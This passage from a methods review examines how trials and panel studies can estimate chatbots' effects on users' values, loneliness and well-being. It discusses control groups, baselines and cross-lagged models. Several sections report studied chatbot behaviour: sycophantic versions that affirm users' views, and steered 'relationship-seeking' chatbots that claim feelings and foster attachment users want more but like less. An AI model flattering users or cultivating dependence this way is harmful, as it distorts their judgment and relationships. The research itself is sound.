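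Ophir and colleagues see another problem with the comparison group. The March analysis used open-ended conversation as its reference, but they would have preferred impersonal conversation, as closer to a placebo. In an analysis that simply compares the arms, the choice of reference changes which differences appear in the table but not the difference between personal and impersonal conversation. The choice still matters for interpretation, because someone who wants to know whether confiding in a chatbot is harmful should compare personal with impersonal topics. Ophir and colleagues note that the impersonal group looked slightly worse on three of the four outcomes, mostly without statistical significance.

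An impersonal chatbot may still influence people, including their values, even if they don't confide in it. Five minutes of advice about a work email might shift someone's priorities as much as five minutes of talking about her childhood. A control group can instead spend the same amount of time on something other than a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had their control group play word games every day.

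### A baseline taken after a week of use

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and contact with other people before the trial began. They took the baseline for emotional dependence and problematic use from the first weekly survey, after participants had already used their assigned chatbot for a week. This is understandable, because it makes little sense to ask people how much they would miss a chatbot they have never used, but these baseline scores may already include part of the effect.

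Suppose that dependence starts at 1.5 on a five-point scale in both arms. The engaging voice raises it to 1.9 within a week and it stays there, while text leaves it at 1.5. At the end of the month, the arms differ by 0.4 points. An analysis of the change since the first weekly survey would find no effect, because neither arm has changed since then. Adjusting for the week-one score as if it were a starting point would also hide much of the effect, because the assignment may already have influenced that score. Adjusting for minutes is risky for the same reason.

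The delay could also make the engaging voice seem to reduce dependence when it had no lasting effect. If people were fascinated by the voice for a week and then grew bored, their dependence would jump and then gradually return to its starting level of 1.5. A comparison that began at the end of the first week would show only the decline.

Comparing the arms' final scores would avoid both errors, because random assignment made the arms similar before anyone used the chatbot. The comparison would be less precise without a baseline but still informative, with more than 300 people in each mode. The researchers could also adjust for measurements taken before the first conversation, such as loneliness or earlier use of ChatGPT.

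Studies of values can avoid the problem. None of the PVQ-RR's 57 portraits mentions AI, so participants can answer them before they first use the chatbot, at the end of the month and again some weeks later. Fang and colleagues took their final scores in the fourth week of use, so they could not have told whether any difference between the groups lasted after people stopped using their assigned chatbot.

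## What do trials that vary the dose or withhold AI add?

Everyone in the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues used the same chatbot, so the trial couldn't compare using it with not using it. Four other trials fill parts of this gap. One varied a chatbot's friendliness across five levels. Another compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, a critical one and no chatbot. Two smaller trials compared chatbot use with word games and with a waiting list. None of the four measured value priorities.

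### Compared with what?

Suppose a month-long trial of values has four arms, and average personal focus, the outcome that Rahman and colleagues used, rises by these amounts:

| Arm | Rise in personal focus | Effect of the flattering chatbot relative to this arm |
|---|---|---|
| No task | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Ten minutes of word games a day | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Neutral chatbot | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Flattering chatbot | 0.30 | |

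All three effects are correct, but they answer different questions.

Comparing the chatbot arm with the no-task arm measures the whole effect of giving people the chatbot, including the daily routine, the reminders and the time they spend thinking about their own lives. If people in the no-task arm use AI on their own (contamination), the difference between the arms shrinks.

Comparing the chatbot with word games controls for the effects of any short daily task on a screen. The comparison works best if the games don't affect the outcome. If they made people more competitive, for instance, the chatbot's effect on self-enhancement would look too small.

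Comparing the two chatbots isolates the effect of flattery, which helps a company decide how its product should behave. But the comparison can't detect effects that both chatbots produce. In the example, most of the rise happens with either chatbot, so a trial with only those two arms would miss that part.

Researchers can also estimate the effect of repetition by comparing people who have many conversations with people who have one. They need to assign people to the two groups at random and measure both groups the same length of time after their last conversation.

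### Five strengths of friendliness

The largest of the four trials varied what its researchers call relationship-seeking behaviour. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have its own feelings and experiences, and acts as if it were invested in the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled this behaviour from inside the model. The researchers were mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

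A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and processes them in layers. The researchers trained a list of their own, called a steering vector, multiplied it by a factor λ, and added the result to the numbers at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model made by Meta. The chatbot was warmest at λ = 1, behaved as usual at λ = 0, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. The trial used these three settings as well as λ = −0.5 and λ = 0.5.

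Written instructions would have been simpler than steering the model, but a user can undo them by asking for a different tone. When simulated users did this, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points, so participants had little chance of changing their own dose.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users whether or not they were right. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Some effects of the "friendly" settings may therefore come from the model agreeing more with users rather than from its friendliness.

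The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, representative of the census in age, gender and race, and randomly assigned about 400 to each of the five strengths. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. They talked to their assigned chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

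### Liking and attachment

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the rise. A trial with only a relationship-seeking chatbot would have shown the decline of about 3 points but not the rise.

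Appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate friendliness, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models and put the median model released in 2025 at λ = 0.28, not far from that peak. A trial that compared only an extremely warm chatbot with an ordinary one might have led researchers to conclude that warmth hardly matters.

Attachment changed differently from liking. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were finished, which the researchers call separation distress. This distress was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking chatbots. It rose in every condition, by 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warmer chatbots. Over the same period, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

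Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" without "liking", a pattern familiar from research on addiction. They classify 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimate one extra such case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. But the rise in distress came mainly from the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect sadness about the ending rather than attachment that built up over the weeks. A few more weeks of conversations, with a later end date, would have helped to distinguish the two.

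### No change in well-being, some change in beliefs

Using a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month made no detectable difference to psychosocial health compared with using a relationship-avoiding one. The effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the effect on social health (mainly loneliness and social ties) was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects of relationship-seeking. This comparison doesn't show whether talking to any chatbot for a month helps or harms, because both groups talked to one.

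Discussing emotional subjects rather than policy left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

Beliefs about AI moved more. At the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking chatbots rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem. They also scored 4.9 points higher on a set of questions about whether AI really is conscious, has feelings or is aware of itself. Most participants still thought AI isn't conscious. These are factual beliefs, not values, although they affect whose interests people think they should consider.

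### One conversation against a month of them

Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session with the chatbot. As in the first trial, the researchers randomly assigned strength, topic and memory. They did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so any direct comparison of the single session with the month is observational. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from people who sign up for one session and a later survey.

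One such comparison is of how many participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study rather than leave at once. After a month, 44% did. Kirk and colleagues describe this as twice as likely as after a single conversation, but their figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio. It implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after one conversation, so the proportion after a month was about one and a half times as high. Part of that difference could be due to different kinds of people volunteering for each study.

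In another comparison, a month of political conversations appeared to improve emotional health by 0.09 standard deviations relative to a single session. The reported interval is 0.08 to 0.25, which is centred on about 0.17, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong. People who had emotional conversations were no better or worse off than the single-session group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations with AI don't harm people directly but take up time they could spend on something more beneficial. This explanation is possible, but it relies on a comparison without random assignment.

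Comparing the randomized effects within each trial is safer. The relationship-seeking chatbots raised belief in AI consciousness by 4.9 points in the month-long trial and by a non-significant 0.9 points in the single-session one. They raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.8 points and a non-significant 1.3 points, respectively. Kirk and colleagues conclude that general beliefs about AI change only with repeated conversations.

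However, the two trials also surveyed people at different times. The month-long group answered on the day of their last conversation, while the single-session group answered about a month after theirs. If a single conversation initially raised belief in AI consciousness by 4.5 points and a fifth of that increase lasted the month, the survey would find the observed increase of 0.9 points, even though the initial effect was almost as large as the month-long group's 4.9 points. The month-long group had no later follow-up, so nobody knows how much of their increase would have remained after the same delay.

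### A chatbot that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. The analysis covers 1,364 of them. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks.

All three chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning, and the challenging version pointed out flaws in them. For the neutral version, a second pass through the model removed approving language from the replies, since such models tend to flatter by default. The topics came from a list of 16, all involving a questionable action, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Flattery is most likely to matter on such topics, so the effects may be larger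 than in everyday use.

The main results compare the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one:

| Outcome | Sycophantic relative to neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family, not the chatbot, for advice | 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, *d* = 0.20 lower |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference, *d* = −0.03 |
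| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference, *d* = −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference, *d* = 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference, *d* = 0.06 |

Users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask the people close to them. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives, although they saw people just as much. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that when a chatbot effortlessly makes people feel understood, their friends seem worse by comparison. As evidence, they report that the drop in satisfaction accompanied a smaller gap between how understood people felt by the chatbot and by other people. This evidence is correlational, because the study didn't randomize how understood participants felt.

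The trial's main results don't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered social satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. If people without AI would have averaged 5.70, like the neutral group, then flattery did harm, but if they would have averaged 5.51, like the sycophantic group, then flattery had no effect and the neutral chatbot helped. Comparing both groups with the arm without AI should settle this, but Ibrahim and colleagues' main results don't include that comparison. The researchers tracked social satisfaction and the preference for AI advice in weekly surveys, and people in the arm without AI answered only the first and last surveys.

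Even comparing the groups on questions they all answered would be hard to interpret. People with a chatbot answered questions after each of the 12 conversations and again every week. Being asked repeatedly how well a chatbot understands you, and how satisfying your friendships are, could make friendships seem inadequate. Frequent questions can also bore people into answering carelessly. The people without AI had neither these repeated surveys nor 12 occasions to think about a personal problem, so any difference between them and the chatbot users would combine the effects of the surveys and the reflection with the effect of the chatbot. A control group that wrote about the same dilemmas and answered the same surveys would remove most of this problem.

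Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less concerned with others than the other two chatbots' advice. This makes the trial more relevant to values than its outcomes suggest. Rahman and colleagues found that one conversation with a chatbot temporarily shifted people towards personal focus, and 12 conversations full of self-focused advice could plausibly make such a shift last. Ibrahim and colleagues could have tested this by including a values questionnaire in the first and last surveys.

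### Word games as a comparison

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both groups typed alone on a device, received reminders and answered the same surveys. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and both groups completed their task on about 6.6 days a week. The comparison therefore isolates the effects specific to chatting with an AI companion.

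The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they said the task affected their relationships. With the 155 people who finished, the margin of error is about ±0.3 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed an effect the size of the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

The groups differed on only one outcome, how much people wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. On a five-point scale, chatbot users averaged 1.95 after a week and 1.94 after two, compared with 1.46 and 1.49 for the word-game players. On the last day, the difference was no longer significant. The chatbot may have reminded people of what they were missing until the novelty passed, or the games may have distracted people from it. Chance could also explain the difference, since there were five outcomes and several surveys.

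People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.52). Guingrich and Graziano propose that chatbots influence people's human relationships because users see a mind in them. But there was a similar but weaker correlation (0.33) among people who played word games, between attributing mental qualities to the games and reporting that the games affected their social lives. Some of the link may therefore come from a habit of giving high ratings to everything, which a study of chatbot users alone could not have shown.

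Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using Replika, while 62% of the game players had kept playing. That doesn't fit well with the idea that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming, at least for people who didn't seek one out. The finding would be much weaker without the comparison to games, because 22% alone could seem high or low.

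Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial in which Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters every day, and 60 others to use AI and the internet as they normally would. This comparison estimates the effect of adding these conversations to ordinary use. It suits a population in which many people already use AI, but the effect becomes smaller as ordinary use becomes more like the assigned use.

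### A waiting list as a comparison

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, a well-being app built around a chatbot. In autumn 2024, they randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to wait. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes the app, and a third team member advises the company and owns shares in it.

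Students with the app ended the six weeks with more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, a fairly clear difference (*d* = 0.33, *p* = 0.002). They also improved slightly more, or declined slightly less, in loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and general flourishing. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably. The main tests, which compared how the two groups changed over the six weeks, gave weaker evidence. Their significant results had *p* values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes. Still, they all favored the app, which is some evidence of a small real benefit.

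Students on the waiting list, who did not have the app, became less lonely over the term, as the app users did. A before-and-after comparison of app users alone would therefore have overstated the app's effect on loneliness. It would also have understated the effect on flourishing, which stayed level among app users but declined slightly among students on the waiting list.

Comparing app users with a waiting list can't separate the chatbot's effects from those of the app's other features or of students' expectations. The researchers told students that they would be using a "science-based well-being app", which may have led them to expect and report an improvement. The app also offered breathing exercises, journaling and suggestions such as paying someone a compliment, any of which might have helped without AI. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that general engagement or demand effects could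 explain some of the results. A version of the app with the same exercises but no chatbot would be a fairer comparison.

### What one session would have got wrong

Researchers might hope to estimate the effect of a month's use by multiplying up the results of a single session. The longer trials show several ways in which this fails:

- In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a one-session test would have overstated the lasting advantage of warm chatbots in engagement almost threefold.
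- Emotional conversations were 2.6 points more engaging than political ones in the first session. Averaged over the month, they had no clear advantage in engagement, and people rated them 4.3 points less helpful.
- The chatbot's friendliness had no detectable effect on whether people said goodbye after one conversation, but it did after a month.
- In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them (*d* = 0.18). After three weeks in the longer trial, sycophancy had no clear effect on how understood people felt by others.

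The last example compares an expectation about one conversation with a general feeling, which is broader. Even so, it shows why it is risky to treat an immediate reaction as the start of a long-term change.

The effects also changed differently over time. The warm chatbots' advantage in engagement faded. Their effect on whether people saw the chatbot as a friend or a tool was about 14 points after a week and then stayed level. The preference for sycophantic advice also appeared early and persisted without growing. The lack of growth in these last two effects suggests that each conversation doesn't simply add the same amount of change. Three or four weeks are too short to show whether the effects would last for a year, or start to grow again as people came to rely on the chatbot.

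### Which outcomes come closest to values?

Several of these trials measured preferences about AI itself. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month of emotional conversations raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 7.5 points relative to political ones. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which appears to use the same four-week ChatGPT trial as Fang and colleagues, participants reported before and after the month whether they would turn to an AI or a human with personal issues. According to the paper, emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. A difference between the arms would be the best evidence for this, since preferences might have changed over the month anyway. The arms differed greatly in exposure, with emotional support making up 43% of conversations among people assigned to personal topics,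 about 10% among those free to talk about anything, and almost none among those assigned to impersonal topics.

A preference for confiding in a chatbot is related to values, but someone who finds that a chatbot gives decent advice late at night may consult it more often and still value their friends just as much.

Kirk and colleagues collected some evidence closer to moral and political views. Participants in the political arms picked policy topics from a list, and the chatbot argued for the proposal. They rated their support before and after each conversation, but the paper's main results don't include those ratings. Once a week, participants also discussed moral dilemmas and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, and the researchers have reserved these results for a separate paper. The donations are especially interesting because participants give up their own money, but comparing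 the five strengths would show only whether a warmer chatbot is better at persuading people to give. To find out whether a month of ordinary chatbot use makes people more or less generous, researchers would need a group without a chatbot and a request for money that no chatbot had discussed with participants.

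## Can following ordinary users over time show cause and effect?

Panel studies can follow ordinary users for much longer than trials can, but their results may reflect selection effects, which are differences between users and non-users that existed before the users started using AI.

In OpenAI's data, emotional cues are more common in voice conversations, but voice probably isn't the cause. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to look for cues such as pet names or requests for support in almost 400,000 ChatGPT conversations. Most cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But in the four-week ChatGPT trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the chatbot's own messages contained such cues more often in text than in either voice mode. The most likely explanation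 is that people choose voice when they want an intimate conversation and text when they want practical help.

Selection could also explain a link between chatbot use and unhappiness. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. The companions may harm these users, but people with few friends may have been unhappy before they started using them.

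Users may also have been changing already. A woman who is becoming more ambitious may start using a chatbot to get ahead at work, and her priorities might have kept shifting without it.

### The cross-lagged panel model

Psychologists usually analyse panel data with the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each variable from both variables at the previous wave. Let *F* be personal focus, the outcome Rahman and colleagues used, and let *U* be daily minutes of chatbot use. Then

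*F*ₜ = *a* + *bF*ₜ₋₁ + *cU*ₜ₋₁ + error

*U*ₜ = *a*′ + *b*′*U*ₜ₋₁ + *c*′*F*ₜ₋₁ + error.

The coefficient of interest is *c*, the expected difference in current personal focus for each extra minute of use at the previous wave, among people who had the same focus at that wave. The coefficient *c*′ measures the relationship in the opposite direction, from focus to later use.

Adjusting for one earlier focus score doesn't fully remove selection, because a single score is a poor guide to a person's usual level. Suppose half of a population is ambitious, with a usual personal focus of +0.5 and a usual 30 minutes of chatbot use a day. The other half usually scores −0.5 and uses a chatbot for 10 minutes a day. At each wave, one coin flip puts a person's focus 0.5 above or below its usual level, and another puts their use 10 minutes above or below its usual level. Use has no effect on focus.

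Everyone who scores exactly 0 at the first wave is either an ambitious person with an unusually low score or someone else with an unusually high one.

| Use at first wave | Who these people are | Average focus at second wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | All from the less ambitious half | −0.5 |
| 20 minutes | Half from each | 0 |
| 40 minutes | All from the ambitious half | +0.5 |

All of them started with the same score, and those who used the chatbot more ended with higher scores, but only because they returned to their usual levels. Across the whole population, a researcher using the model would estimate that 20 extra minutes of use raise later focus by 0.33 points, and that an extra point of focus raises later use by 6.7 minutes. The researcher could easily report a self-reinforcing cycle of ambition and AI use even though neither affects the other.

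When stable differences between people are the only link between use and an outcome, the false effect in standard deviations is

*r*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *r*²),

where *r* is the correlation between use and the outcome, and *s* is the outcome's correlation with itself from one wave to the next. This is the formula used earlier for an imperfect loneliness questionnaire, because a temporary fluctuation hides a person's usual level just as measurement error does. With *r* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.7, the false effect is 0.06. That is small, but in a panel of 2,000 people it would be almost four times its standard error, and a larger panel would only make it look more certain.

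*Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (Lucas, 2023) found in simulated data that the model is very likely to produce such false effects under realistic assumptions. It can also underestimate real effects.

### Comparing people with themselves

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, proposed a version that separates stable differences between people from changes within a person, now known as the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It first splits each score into three parts:

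*F*ₜ = group average at wave *t* + *S* + *f*ₜ

*U*ₜ = group average at wave *t* + *T* + *u*ₜ.

*S* and *T* are a person's stable distances from the group averages, and *f*ₜ and *u*ₜ are her temporary departures from her own usual level. The model then applies the cross-lagged equations to the departures alone:

*f*ₜ = *bf*ₜ₋₁ + *cu*ₜ₋₁ + error

*u*ₜ = *b*′*u*ₜ₋₁ + *c*′*f*ₜ₋₁ + error.

Now *c* shows whether a person who uses a chatbot more than her own average at one wave has a higher personal focus than her own average at the next. In the invented population, ambitious people average +0.5 both after a wave with 40 minutes of use and after a wave with 20, so *c* is correctly zero.

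The choice of model also matters with real data. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) applied both models to six waves of data from 4,671 American adolescents on how much smoking they saw in films and how much they smoked. The cross-lagged estimates differed in size, statistical significance and even sign, and the second model fitted the data better. But the second model needs at least three waves, and 39% of the 270 studies in a review Usami co-wrote had only two.

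Values are hard to study this way because they are very stable. In Japanese data that Usami describes, stable differences between adolescents made up about 25% of the variation in depressive symptoms but 75% in body mass index. If value priorities are more like body mass index, little change within people remains to analyse, and some of that is measurement error. A related model also separates out the error, but it needs at least four waves of data, and perhaps about ten for reliable estimates.

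*The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) reports that some researchers still defend the older model on the grounds that many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences between people. This objection has some force for values. Suppose a man started using chatbots in 2023, came to care more about success over the next year, and stayed that way. A panel that began in 2025 would record his new priorities as his usual level, and the second model would set them aside as a stable difference. The older model would keep the difference, but it couldn't distinguish him from someone who had always been ambitious. A result of zero from the second model is therefore evidence only about changes during the study.

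### Causes that vary over time

Neither model removes causes that change during the study. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, give the example of people who are happier after days when they talk more. A party may make someone talkative that evening and happy for several days. Her talkativeness would then predict her happiness the next day, even if the model adjusted for how happy she already was, because the party caused both.

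A new job could do the same in a study of AI and values. It might lead a woman to use a chatbot every day from the first week and, over the next year, make her care more about achievement. Because her chatbot use would increase before her priorities changed, the chatbot would appear to have changed her, even if researchers compared her only with her earlier self.

Gradual personal trends cause a similar problem. The random-intercept model assumes that, apart from temporary departures, everyone stays at a constant distance from the group average. Someone who has grown steadily lonelier for years doesn't fit that assumption. Usami describes other models that give each person their own trend, but they can't account for a sudden event such as a new job either.

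### A year of turning to chatbots for company

The longest study discussed here, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), followed more than 2,000 adults from four Western countries for 12 months and measured their loneliness. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that four surveys, four months apart, asked participants how often they had used chatbots socially, for instance for companionship or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants had done so.

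The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness:

| | One question about emotional isolation | Broader measure of social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Did lonelier people later use chatbots more? | Yes | Yes |
| Did people who used chatbots more later become lonelier? | Yes | No significant effect |

The first row is direct evidence of selection, and both measures show it. If loneliness leads people to use chatbots, a survey that compares users with non-users at one moment will make chatbots look more harmful than they are.

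In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the disagreement in the second row to a difference in how stable the two measures are. Emotional isolation is a feeling that can change in a few months, while social connection is closer to a settled view of oneself, which she would not expect a chatbot to change. If that is right, value priorities would probably be hard to change too.

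The disagreement has other possible explanations. An effect that is significant on one measure and not on the other may be similar in size on both. A less stable measure is also more prone to false effects in any analysis that doesn't fully separate out stable differences between people. With *r* = 0.2, the formula above gives a false effect of 0.10 for an outcome that correlates at 0.5 with itself from wave to wave, and 0.04 for one that correlates at 0.8.

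Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, such as moving house or a breakup, which covers some of the causes that vary over time but not gradual changes, such as drifting apart from a close friend. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution, but the Association for Psychological Science's article says that increased chatbot use "led to" isolation.

The same article describes an experiment by Dunn and others that avoided selection bias by randomly assigning university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to a student, and the chatbot was no better than the journal. This gives little reason to recommend chatbots for loneliness, but it doesn't show that they make it worse.

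### Six months in Japan

A larger study, *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and distinguished between uses of ChatGPT. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT more questions or sought more advice from it tended to be lonelier, and loneliness was associated with lower well-being. This link between ChatGPT use and well-being through loneliness did not appear over the six months.

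The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-term. Selection can explain the same pattern even if ChatGPT has no effect. If lonely people ask it for more advice, use and loneliness will be correlated at any moment, but use need not predict later changes in loneliness.

Programming was the one use that predicted change. People who used ChatGPT for it declined in well-being, and loneliness did not explain the decline. Programmers may have had a stressful half-year at work, or the result may be chance. With seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is about 30%.

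### Assigned users and usual users

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes the five-week Microsoft study in which some people talked every day to an assigned chatbot about social and emotional matters and others used AI as usual.

The researchers formed the groups in this study by balancing them on gender, mental health conditions and previous AI use, although the design resembles a randomized trial. They mention random distribution only when they explain how they balanced previous use. Unlike random assignment, balancing makes groups similar only in the characteristics that researchers choose. If people who were more open to confiding in a machine ended up in the chatbot group, the balancing would not have revealed it.

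The analysis subtracts one group's change from the other's, a method called difference-in-differences. For attachment to AI, the calculation is

60.8% rise among assigned users − 27.8% rise among usual users = 33.0 percentage points,

with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 63.7. The subtraction removes stable differences between the groups and anything that affected both equally. It gives the effect of the assigned conversations only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

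There is reason to doubt that here. Assigned users rated the chatbot they had been given, while usual users rated AI in general. Assigned users also started out less satisfied than usual users (3.41 against 3.73 out of 5) and found AI less helpful. Some of their later enthusiasm may have come from getting to know an unfamiliar product.

Percentages also make the changes look large. On a five-point scale, a one-point rise is 100% for someone who starts at 1 but only 25% for someone who starts at 4. On average, participants still disagreed that they felt attached to AI. The groups differed significantly on four of the 20 outcomes and subscales in the main analysis, and only the difference in perceived empathy (25.8 points) would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

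Interpersonal orientation, which reflects how much people like spending time with others, is the closest of these outcomes to a value. It rose by 5.4% among assigned users and by 2.2% among usual users, but the difference of 3.2 points could easily be due to chance (interval −0.9 to 7.2). Chandra and colleagues still interpret the 5.4% rise as a sign that emotional use of AI can improve human relationships.

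### What a company's logs can show

People often misremember how much they use a chatbot, but the company that runs it records their use. Phang and colleagues used ChatGPT's logs to study its heaviest voice users. Each day they added to their sample the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode, and kept them in it from then on. After limiting the sample to people who mostly spoke English, they had about 6,000 users.

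Emotional use was highly concentrated among a small share of users. For most cues, the majority of these users triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. Cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

This concentration is a problem for any study that reports averages. If emotional conversations changed people's values by half a standard deviation, but only a tenth of participants had such conversations, the average change would be 0.05 standard deviations. The four-week trial would probably have missed an effect of that size.

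The researchers also tracked how emotional each person's conversations were over time. Among people with at least 14 days of use, the share of conversations with emotional cues mostly stayed level or fell, though it rose for a small group. Some of the declines may be regression to the mean. People entered the sample on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and if conversations on such days tend to be more emotional, later ones would look calmer even if ChatGPT had no effect.

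Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the increases came from the chatbot's behaviour or from events in people's lives. Logs don't record those events or people's values. Surveys can fill some of these gaps, and 4,076 users answered one in November 2024. Users who called ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations, which suggests that the classifiers measure something real. But users chose whether to answer, and a single survey can't show whether anyone changed. Repeated surveys linked to logs, with participants' consent, would combine an accurate record of use with a measure of change.

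### Following values as well as use

These studies measured feelings, well-being and views of AI, not value priorities or political attitudes. A long-running panel could add a values questionnaire at modest cost. One possible model is a six-wave American panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. Its final questionnaire, *AI Trends_Wave6*, has sections on AI use, delegating tasks to AI, knowledge of AI and personality, but no section is headed values or politics.

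Six waves are enough to separate stable differences between people from changes within a person. The panel also admits people who don't use AI yet but are open to it, so researchers can measure them before they start. It excludes people who neither use AI nor want to. They are a possible comparison group, but perhaps not the best one, since they probably differ from users in many ways. A better comparison might be between people who start using AI early in the study and equally willing people who start later. Researchers would still need to know why each person started when they did, because a promotion or a divorce could lead someone both to try AI and to change their priorities.

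## How can AI's effect be told apart from changes happening anyway?

During a study, participants get older and may live through an election, a wave of news about AI or a change of season. Any of these can change their answers whether or not they use a chatbot. Such a change, which would have happened across the whole population without AI use, is called a secular trend. Researchers can easily mistake it for an effect of AI if they only compare people's answers before and after a period of use.

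People's values also seem to vary with the time of year. *Seasonal cycles in basic human values* (Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller, 2026) analysed answers that 31,981 Americans gave to Schwartz's older values survey between 2007 and 2020. Four of the ten values followed a consistent yearly cycle. Achievement and power peaked in January and early February, conformity in February and March, and benevolence in April and October. Self-enhancement as a whole was falling in the last week of December and rising in the first week of January. A trial that surveyed people at New Year and again four weeks later might therefore find that they cared more about success, whether or not they had used a chatbot.

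The seasonal differences are small for any one person, but the effects of chatbots may be small too. Selection may also explain part of the pattern, because people chose when to visit the survey's website, and those who visit in January may be more ambitious all year. Still, Bazaz and colleagues warn that seasonal cycles can mislead before-and-after studies of values.

News about AI probably matters most for outcomes that concern AI itself, such as trust in it. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 48% of US adults had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in December 2022.

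It is safer to measure a comparison group on the same dates than to list the past month's events and adjust for them, because it is hard to know which events changed people's answers. *Under renovation*, a study of large societal events and moral ideologies, found that changes in unemployment did not directly predict changes in any of five types of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty.

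### Subtracting the other group's change

Suppose one company gives its staff a chatbot in October and a similar company does not. Researchers survey employees at both in September and January and calculate the average personal focus at each company.

| | September | January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with the chatbot | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Company without it | −0.10 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
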